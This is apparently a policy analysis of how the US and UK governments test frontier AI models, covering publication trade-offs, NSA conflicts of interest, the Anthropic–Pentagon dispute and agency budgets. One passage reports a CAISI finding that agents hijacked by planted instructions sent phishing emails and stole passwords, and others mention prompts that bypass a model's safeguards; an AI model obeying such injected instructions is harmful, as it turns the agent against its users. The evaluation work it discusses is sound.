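On July 30, the Pentagon removed public links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports by DOT&E, its weapons-testing office. The reports described how well major weapons had performed. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relayed a Bloomberg story. Official access now requires a military identity card, which the government issues after an FBI background check.

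According to Terrill, a defense official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses. In a statement quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the department warned that AI could "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles.

It is reasonable to worry that facts which are harmless separately can be damaging when combined. One report might mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain, another might list the ships that carry it, and a third might reveal that its replacement is two years late. None of these facts is secret, but an enemy can combine them to work out when and where to attack. A human analyst could always have found this connection, but an AI model can look for thousands like it across 25 years of reports in a few hours.

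The argument justifies caution about future reports much better than it justifies removing old ones, which people have had years to copy. The removal was also incomplete. On August 17, anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's website, according to the watchdog group POGO.

The Pentagon also took these reports offline after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for reasons unrelated to AI. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, described the reasoning as "why advertise that our weapons don't work," according to the Center for Public Integrity. He favored putting the reports back online to hold weapons programs accountable. They later returned, and in May 2026 the office's website still listed every annual report since 2000. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon tried to restrict the reports by marking them as sensitive unclassified information,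 but dropped the idea after a public backlash.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on August 12 to restore the reports. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cited a law requiring the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any annual report that is classified or restricted. POGO pointed to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

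The Pentagon's argument applies less well to CAISI's scores. A weapons report can reveal a defect in equipment that troops will use for years, whereas CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes a product that an adversary can download and test for itself. A list of American networks that a model had broken into would be much more like the weapons reports, and the NSA would have good reason to keep it secret.

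### What secrecy costs

Small choices in a test can change its result, and outsiders can spot a bad choice only if they know about it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Suppose the NSA used the wrong prompt and measured a model's success rate at 47 percent when the threshold was 50. The developer would probably recognize the mistake at once, but only if the NSA told it how the test had worked.

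Two of CAISI's reports also give different ExploitBench scores for the same model, GLM-5.2. The full GLM-5.2 assessment gives 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published within a week of it, gives 24 percent. The testers may have used different settings or averaged the results differently, and the gap is too small to affect the conclusion that Kimi K3 did better, with 32 percent. Because both GLM-5.2 scores are public, researchers outside the government can compare them and ask which is right, which they could not do if the scores were classified.

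Publishing the method also lets readers disagree with how CAISI combines its results. CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, and estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves. Every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

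CAISI gave five subjects, including hacking and mathematics, equal weight in its combined figure. A bank that cares mainly about hacking can ignore that figure and look at the hacking benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 32 percent and the other model 71 percent. It can also see from a note that CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks.

Buyers have the most to gain from such reports. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by almost 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, and many of the companies using them had no security testers of their own. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. A company that read about these results could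 choose another model or keep the agent away from its email.

Allies can check their own work against published results. Both UK AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2, and each concluded that it was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although UK AISI's longer exercises put it closer to the older Opus 4.5. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. All three governments could examine Z.ai's GLM models because the weights are public. They can't do the same with an unreleased American model unless its developer agrees, so if the American result is secret, allies have nothing to compare.

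Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials are using their power well. In the same month as the pause, the government had Anthropic shut off Fable 5 because officials feared users could get around its safeguards with certain prompts. Amrith Ramkumar, the Journal reporter who had revealed the pause, said few specifics were known, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Officials had good reason not to publish the prompts, but they could have said how often the prompts worked and whether they also worked on competing models. This would have helped the public judge whether Anthropic deserved to be singled out.

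The unpublished August framework raises the same problem. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records about it and sued, and the government handed over 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the policy as "very partly" revealed.

### Ways to disclose part of a result

Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants governments to check powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable." *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that other people could check. But a test question, unlike a proof, may lose its value once everyone has read it, so governments need ways to publish part of a result.

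| Option | What stays secret | Who can use the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish scores but not tasks | Questions and attack methods | Everyone | Outsiders can't judge how good the tasks are |
| Delay publication | Everything, until a fix or a release | Everyone, but later | The result may be out of date |
| Publish a report with a classified annex | Details about particular targets or sources | Everyone gets the conclusion, and officials with clearances get the rest | The agency decides what belongs in the annex |
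| Brief Congress | Everything | Lawmakers on the relevant committees | Buyers, researchers and most allies learn nothing |

The first option already works in both countries. CAISI's private test of hacking safeguards has 30 malicious requests. The GLM-5.2 report describes their subjects, how CAISI scored the answers and how often the model complied, without releasing the requests. UK AISI publishes its hacking results in a similar way, naming the models and giving their success rates. In December it also disclosed a configuration mistake that had made its Zero Energy range easier than intended, so critics could argue about how much the mistake mattered.

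The joint report on Kimi K3 omits a little more. Its text gives the results of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as averages. On UK AISI's range The Last Ones, they completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The average still shows how far behind Kimi K3 was, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two American models, since one might have reached step 32 and the other step 25.

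Delaying publication works best when the delay ends with a specific event, such as a patch or a model's release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, and published the hacking results in December. It held some older findings much longer. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models, and disclosed that internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. By July the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months. A company planning its defenses in late 2025 could have used the earlier figure.

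Even a month can be a long delay when a model is already public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16. CAISI finished testing it on July 8 and published the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). By then, anyone had been able to download and use the model for a month. CAISI and UK AISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. That was early enough to warn defenders, but the two institutes had to base the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

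A classified annex would suit the NSA's benchmark well. The public part could name the model and version, give the number of tasks and the margin of error, and state whether the model passed the threshold. The annex could contain the tasks and what they reveal about real networks. An outside assessor with clearances, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could check that the two parts agreed. But a legal requirement to produce a public part may not keep it public. The law required DOT&E to produce an unclassified version of its weapons reports, and the Pentagon still removed it from public view.

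Briefings to Congress are the easiest option for an agency to accept, and they can cover things that it could never publish. But they depend on the agency's cooperation. Warren and Norcross both sit on armed services committees, yet they complained in August that the Pentagon had not provided the congressionally required analysis of its cuts to the testing office. A briefing also would not have met Budd's request, because he wanted researchers and companies to be able to use CAISI's work.

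## Can an agency judge a model it also uses?

The NSA tests AI models that it also wants for its own work, and it decides how much to reveal about those tests. It has to judge how much harm a model could do, but as a spy agency it wants the most capable model available, preferably before its rivals have it. A model that can break into well-defended networks is both dangerous and useful, so the same test result can give the NSA a reason to delay the model's public release and a reason to start using it.

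Suppose an unreleased version of Gemini finds 200 unknown flaws in routers that foreign governments use. While only the NSA has the model, perhaps 5 percent of the flaws that are still secret become known each month, so the agency loses about 26 percent of the 200 in six months. If Google released the model and the monthly rate rose to 30 percent, the agency would lose about 88 percent over the same period. The figures are invented, but they show why the NSA might want to delay the release even if the public faced little danger.

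Early access also gives the NSA director an incentive to set a low threshold for covered frontier models, because a lower threshold may let the agency see more models before their release. The conflict of interest could also make the agency too lenient if it wanted to stay on good terms with a supplier.

The director decides which models are dangerously good at hacking and also commands US Cyber Command, which wants to hack with them. The command intends to use the strongest models it can find, including Chinese ones if its operators want them. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, summed up this approach as "no politics" in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*.

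### Software flaws and AI models

The NSA has long faced a similar choice about software flaws. If it finds one in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, whose fix will protect both American hospitals and foreign spies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, hoping nobody else finds it.

The agency reportedly used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit one Windows flaw for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread through unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

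That November the White House published its rules for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A board of agencies weighs each flaw's value to spies against the danger of leaving it open. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, but the members also include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, and each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director only to consult other officials about the threshold for models. On paper, the NSA therefore has more power over the label for a model that can find thousands of flaws than over the handling of a single flaw.

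Keeping a flaw secret helps the spies and leaves the public exposed, so the board can see whose interest it is favoring. But delaying a model can give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems while the NSA uses the model abroad, so an outsider who sees only the delay can't tell which purpose it serves.

A model also finds new flaws that a board has to decide about. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000, far too many to discuss one by one.

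### How the NSA uses Mythos

Axios reported that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating access for other agencies, so CISA's lack of access may not have been a deliberate choice to put spying ahead of defense.

Accounts of how the NSA uses Claude Mythos differ. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Two months later, according to Defense One, The New York Times described the use as experimental. Officials told the newspaper that the NSA was testing the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

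Evaluating a model on a foreign network is hard to separate from using it there. If Mythos finds a way into a Russian ministry's network, the NSA learns that the model can defeat real defenses and also gains access to the ministry. The break-in is better evidence of danger than any simulated range could provide, but the agency can hardly share it with Anthropic or CAISI without exposing the operation.

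The two uses can also conflict. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a firewall that protects both an American air base and a Chinese shipyard. Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer would make the base safer but would also close a way into the shipyard's network. The older process for software flaws could be used to decide whether to report it, as long as the NSA submitted the flaw to the board.

Anthropic's engineers can help the NSA get the best performance out of Mythos, which every evaluator needs to do. But if the agency comes to depend on them for its own operations, it will later have to judge new models from a company whose staff it needs.

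### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

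In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, and two days later the company refused. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which relied on the appeals court's opinion.

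President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency, not just the military, to stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim."

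The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticizing the government. She saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

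Lin's ruling against one designation remained in effect after the appeals court let the other stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, while the petition was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

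The department has a reasonable argument about its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the maker of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. A commander can't rely on a model that might refuse part of a plan. But this argument concerns Claude's reliability as a military product, not how much harm a criminal could do with it.

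Defense One reported that the NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic. So one part of the Defense Department was removing Claude from its systems while another was using a Claude model to test military defenses. These positions are compatible if the department's objection is to the contract terms. Still, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether a later NSA decision about one of its models was purely technical.

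In June, the Commerce Department's export controls cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 despite the exceptions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). According to the Brennan Center, Commerce apparently acted after another company warned it of a loophole in the restrictions on finding software flaws. The decision raised questions about whether the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had played a part, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

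CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models during the dispute. It had access to Mythos Preview in April and published a hacking score for it in July. CAISI wasn't trying to buy Claude for military use, so it had no reason to fight over the terms. But the NSA also kept its access to Mythos Preview, so this case doesn't prove that a developer will cooperate only with a civilian tester.

### The encryption warnings

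The conflict is sharper with encryption, because the NSA both breaks codes and protects them. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

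VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reported that all three had, with Anthropic pausing in October and Google in November. According to a New York Times report summarized in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

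On December 2, the NSA publicly called for faster replacement of vulnerable encryption. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, but it did not name the algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The news sharply lowered the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

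A secret weakness in widely used encryption would be extremely valuable to a codebreaking agency, which could read foreign messages, including old ones it had stored, until its targets changed their systems. A public warning shortens that period because foreign governments will also hurry to upgrade. The December warning is therefore good evidence that the NSA put defense ahead of at least some intelligence gathering. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

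It is harder to judge whether the NSA should have issued the warning earlier. The private conversations began in the summer, but the companies are not publishing their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't work out how long the agency knew about a weakness before warning the people who relied on the encryption. Officials may have needed time to check the findings and write instructions. They did not have to wait for replacement encryption, because NIST had been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024.

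Reuters reported that the NSA is considering much tighter control. Under its proposed rules, AI company staff would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. It is unclear whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department was previously responsible for controlling the spread of cryptography.

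A right to the first look would put the NSA in much the same position as when it discovers a software flaw. But no known board would decide whether to disclose a mathematical result, delay it or let the agency use it. The companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress, yet VandeHei does not describe CAISI having any say in the pause or the warning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to make these decisions, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue." Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that lead applies to cryptography, the pause could have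 used up almost two-thirds of it.

The rules could also divide the companies' own staff. The US government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work so highly that they can no longer read it.

### Models the government held back

VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models," and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." He did not name the models or say how many. Some may be cases already public, such as the June restrictions on Anthropic or the staged release of GPT-5.6.

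The June order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but officials could have rejected a model under another law or asked the company to hold it back. A company has strong reason to comply with such a request when it sells to the government and has watched the Pentagon try to ban a competitor.

A formal license requirement would at least produce a decision that a company could challenge in court. A private request may come with no written reason, and the public may never learn that the model existed. VandeHei found the secrecy puzzling but called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking."

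What happened to the rejected models afterward would be the best evidence of whether there was a conflict of interest, but VandeHei does not say. If the NSA kept using a model that the public couldn't have, the rejection worked like a decision to keep a software flaw secret. An intelligence motive is much less likely if the company shelved the model entirely.

### Will developers keep sharing?

Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos during the lawsuit. According to their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also reported their encryption findings to the government promptly. But they then had to stop the research. A company that had kept quiet could have continued, which gives the next company that finds something alarming an incentive not to report it.

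Companies still have reasons to report such a discovery. It is difficult to hide, and officials would probably treat a company more harshly if they learned of it from someone else. If all three companies paused, none lost much ground to the others. But the joint statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests limited patience for delay.

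The supply-chain label may do more lasting damage. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. When the court declined to suspend the label in the spring, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description leaves out how other developers might react.

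A worried developer could withhold from the NSA an early version of a model, a copy with reduced safeguards or its engineers' doubts about a test. It probably wouldn't refuse to show the finished model, since a refusal would look hostile. The NSA would still formally have access, and it might not realize that its results had become less reliable.

### The user's advantage

Supporters of the NSA's role can reply that people who use a tool learn things other testers miss. A US official said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). CAISI could not have discovered those flaws on a simulated network. Regular users also see how often the model gets stuck, how much help it needs and which defenses stop it.

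VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. UK AISI's tests suggest that a civilian institute can develop much of the same skill, but doing so would take time, and the government needs results now.

This argument strongly supports using the NSA's evidence but does little to justify letting its director decide alone. The Pentagon already separates providing evidence from making the final judgment when it tests weapons. Soldiers and pilots take part in trials because they know how the equipment behaves, but in 1983 Congress created DOT&E so that the services buying a weapon would not be the only judges of whether it worked.

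### Dividing the decision

Separate teams inside the NSA would be the easiest safeguard to introduce. Evaluators could receive evidence from the agency's hackers but not give them an unreleased model, or findings about it, until the developer released the model. But the agency's cybersecurity directorate handles both intelligence collection and cyberdefense, and its head, David Imbordino, wants AI to help analysts sort through the data they collect, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Both teams would also answer to the director who sets the threshold.

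Requiring a civilian agency to agree to any delay would be a stronger check. Suppose the NSA and CAISI would each wrongly delay 20 percent of harmless models, and their mistakes were independent. If a delay needed both agencies' consent, only 4 percent of harmless models would be delayed. But if each agency recognized 90 percent of dangerous models, both would recognize only 81 percent, so the share that escaped a delay would rise from 10 to 19 percent. A compromise would let either agency start a short delay but require both to agree to extend it.

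The civilian agency would have to be willing to disagree, because its approval offers little protection if it simply accepts the NSA's analysis. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, had made a standard. NIST then advised people to stop using it.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
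|---|---|---|
| Separate NSA teams | Hackers influencing a test or using an unreleased model | One director leads both teams |
| Consent from CAISI | A delay that mainly helps intelligence work | More dangerous models may escape a delay |
| A board of agencies, as for software flaws | One agency's interests deciding the outcome | Slow, and security agencies could dominate it |
| A ban on spying with models the government holds back | The NSA gaining from a delay | Outsiders can't easily check compliance |

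The last option most directly addresses the incentive. If the NSA could use a held-back model to protect American networks but not to break into foreign ones, it would gain much less from a delay. The NSA would object that China would not observe a similar limit. The agency might also lose its most realistic tests, which involve foreign networks. A narrower version could allow those tests but require the NSA to record them and report any flaws to the existing board. Cleared inspectors could then compare the model's logs with the board's records.

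## Who has the staff, money and computing power?

Requiring CAISI's consent before the government delays a model would be a weak check if CAISI couldn't afford to test the model itself. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. ABC News reported in November that this is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would put that budget at roughly $80 million. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with CAISI's.

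The other public figures are patchy, and some are old:

| Body | Money | Technical staff | Computing and secure facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | No public figure known | Cloud servers for open-weight models (July 2026); agreements that allow classified tests (May 2026) |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year (estimate from a November 2026 press comparison) | More than 30 researchers (May 2024) | Unknown share of £1.5 billion in computing for government and academia (May 2024) |
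| NSA | Classified; would share in a reported $9 billion chip request for spy agencies (May 2026) | Unknown for AI testing | Classified networks, reportedly short of the newest chips (May 2026) |
| Dstl | No figure known for AI work | No figure known for AI work | Secure laboratories, including Porton Down |

The British headcount comes from the AI Security Institute and is more than two years old. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that the team had grown during the year, but did not say by how much. VandeHei reported that tens of thousands of service members, civilians and contractors work in the compound that houses the NSA's headquarters, though most of them presumably have nothing to do with testing AI.

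### CAISI's budget

The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST's total budget is $1.85 billion, so CAISI would get at most about 0.5 percent of it.

At a hypothetical cost of $250,000 per employee per year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Liu's proposal for research centers assumed the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff for hacking tests alone, whereas CAISI also covers biology, chemistry, Chinese models and standards.

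Pay makes hiring harder. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 in 2026, and AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Representative Obernolte's bill to authorize CAISI would let the center hire a limited number of "critical technical experts." Agencies often use categories like this to get around the normal hiring and pay rules. According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit and then withdrew it.

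His bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. He called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it too, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Congress had not settled funding for fiscal 2027 by November, and the temporary funding law runs out on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

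In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. OpenAI, which had argued for a civilian evaluator, has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

CAISI can stretch its budget by partnering with companies. The DualChem benchmark, for example, came from its partnership with Scale AI. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, so CAISI still needs enough chemists and statisticians of its own to check a partner's work.

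### What it costs to test an agent

A chemistry quiz takes little computing power because the model reads a short question and writes a short answer. An agent trying to break into a network may work for hours, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It often has to reread much of what it has already done, and testers have to repeat each task.

UK AISI's median cost for one GPT-6.2 Astra run on its Zero Energy range was $168. Suppose a tester wanted 100 tasks of that length, about the number needed earlier to settle Gemini's borderline score, and ran each one 10 times:

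100 tasks × 10 runs × $168 = $168,000

The same test would cost $429,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429. Forty such tests at the lower price would cost about $6.7 million, or two-thirds of CAISI's maximum budget. The actual cost could be lower, because most tasks are shorter than Zero Energy, or higher, because a median doesn't reflect a few very expensive runs.

Time is also a problem. At a median of 15.4 hours each, 1,000 runs would take 15,400 hours. To finish within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, the tester would need to do more than 20 runs at once, each with its own copy of the simulated network.

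Building the tasks can cost more than running them. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range. If four engineers worked on a range for that long at $250,000 a year each, their time would cost about $417,000, enough for nearly 2,500 runs at $168 each. The Astra models have already beaten Zero Energy, so the institute needs a harder range to test the next model.

### The NSA's reported billions

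The Washington Sun reported in September 2026 that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year on testing models, mostly on computing. No public budget document confirms the figure.

If the NSA really is spending billions, much of the money is probably going to chips and data centers that it will also use for intelligence work. The agency may run longer tests, and computing on a classified network probably costs more than commercial computing, but the cost of individual runs can't explain spending on that scale. At $168 per run, $1 billion would buy about 6 million runs, enough for almost 6,000 tests of the size described above, and there are far fewer frontier models than that.

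The best public evidence supports this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a story from The New York Times, described a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips and the infrastructure to run them. Congress still had to approve the request, but the administration was moving $800 million from other programs to buy computing capacity sooner. The money was for several agencies, which wanted to use AI models as well as test them. The Washington Sun's figure might describe part of the same spending, though that is a guess.

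Even the $800 million is 80 times CAISI's annual maximum. The comparison exaggerates the gap in testing resources, because CAISI can rent commercial servers while spy agencies need their own isolated data centers. Nobody has published what share of the chip money will pay for tests.

In May, classified networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT needed. The shortage had made it harder for the NSA and CIA to test or use those models. Money alone could not fix this quickly, because Amazon and other providers would have to build separate data centers with stricter security and enough power and liquid cooling for the new chips. The NSA also needed a separate deal with OpenAI, because the company's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

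White House chief of staff Susie Wiles let the NSA keep using Claude Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, partly to work around the chip shortage, since the model could run on older chips. Ten days after the story appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The NSA would be judging the whole industry while it had trouble running one of the leading companies' newest models on its own secure networks.

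Defense One (2026) reported in August that federal customers had gained access to GPT-5.6 through a government-approved commercial service. But OpenAI had released the model to the public in July, so this was too late for a pre-deployment test. The NSA could run some tests on unclassified networks, but its questions might expose secrets.

### Lending staff

Agencies can share expertise by lending each other employees for a fixed period while the employees keep their original jobs. Americans call this a detail, and the British call it a secondment. An NSA hacker on detail to CAISI could explain which steps in a simulated attack are unrealistic. A CAISI statistician at the NSA could work out how many secret tasks the agency needs before it labels a model.

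The TRAINS Taskforce is a looser arrangement, in which member agencies contribute their own experts to joint work. That helps an institute with $10 million, but the experts' first duty is to their own agencies. If a foreign government attacked American networks during a test of Gemini, the NSA would probably want its experts back.

The best-documented arrangements for exchanging staff are between civilian institutes. Britain's agreement with the United States covers staff exchanges, and its 2024 partnership with Canada's institute was also meant to allow secondments. The clearest links with intelligence agencies are through senior officials. In May 2024, UK AISI's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. Senior advisers can help the institute make contacts, but they don't build cyber ranges. There is no known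 public count of NSA staff on detail to CAISI, or of Dstl scientists on secondment to UK AISI.

The Trump administration has also looked for outside help. Executive Order 14409 gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, which places technology specialists in agencies. The order did not reserve any of them for testing models. The 2025 AI Action Plan had suggested a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for the Defense Department, CAISI and other agencies. A hackathon can find flaws, but agencies would still need a team available whenever a developer hands over a new model.

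### Clearances and foreign experts

Clearances can also delay new staff. About 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for theirs in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA helps design the NSA's classified test, but few of these recruits were likely to test models, because the agency was rebuilding after heavy cuts and giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. But if a clearance took six months, a researcher recruited to test one model might not start until its successor was out.

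Foreign nationals face a bigger obstacle because an American clearance normally requires US citizenship. Britain can clear some foreigners, but it usually requires several years of residence and reserves certain posts for its own citizens. These rules matter because frontier AI research is international, and Beaumont described UK AISI's experts as "drawn from around the world." A Canadian at the institute could run an unclassified chemistry test but might not be allowed to hear Dstl's chemists discuss the answers.

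A civilian institute that does mostly unclassified work can therefore recruit more quickly and from a larger group of people. Classifying more of the testing would reduce that advantage.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within days.

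Accounts differ on why Chris Fall got the job instead of Burns. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

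It was reasonable to worry about Burns, a former Anthropic employee, judging Anthropic and its rivals. Governments often handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer. That would have been awkward at CAISI because Anthropic is one of its main partners, but removing Burns may have discouraged other researchers at AI companies from applying.

Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI, and Commerce expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The permanent post was still vacant in early November. Raman has to run CAISI alongside the rest of NIST.

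The technical work continued despite the turnover. CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days of the news that Fall was leaving, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. The turnover probably did more harm in Washington, where CAISI had no permanent director to argue for its budget or defend its role. Developers also had to deal with a new head of CAISI just as the rules for testing their models were changing.

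### Is the NSA the only agency with the skills?

VandeHei claims that only the NSA has the skills and staff to red-team top models or handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim is more plausible for encryption, which is the NSA's specialty. It is too strong for red-teaming, since CAISI has tested unreleased models too.

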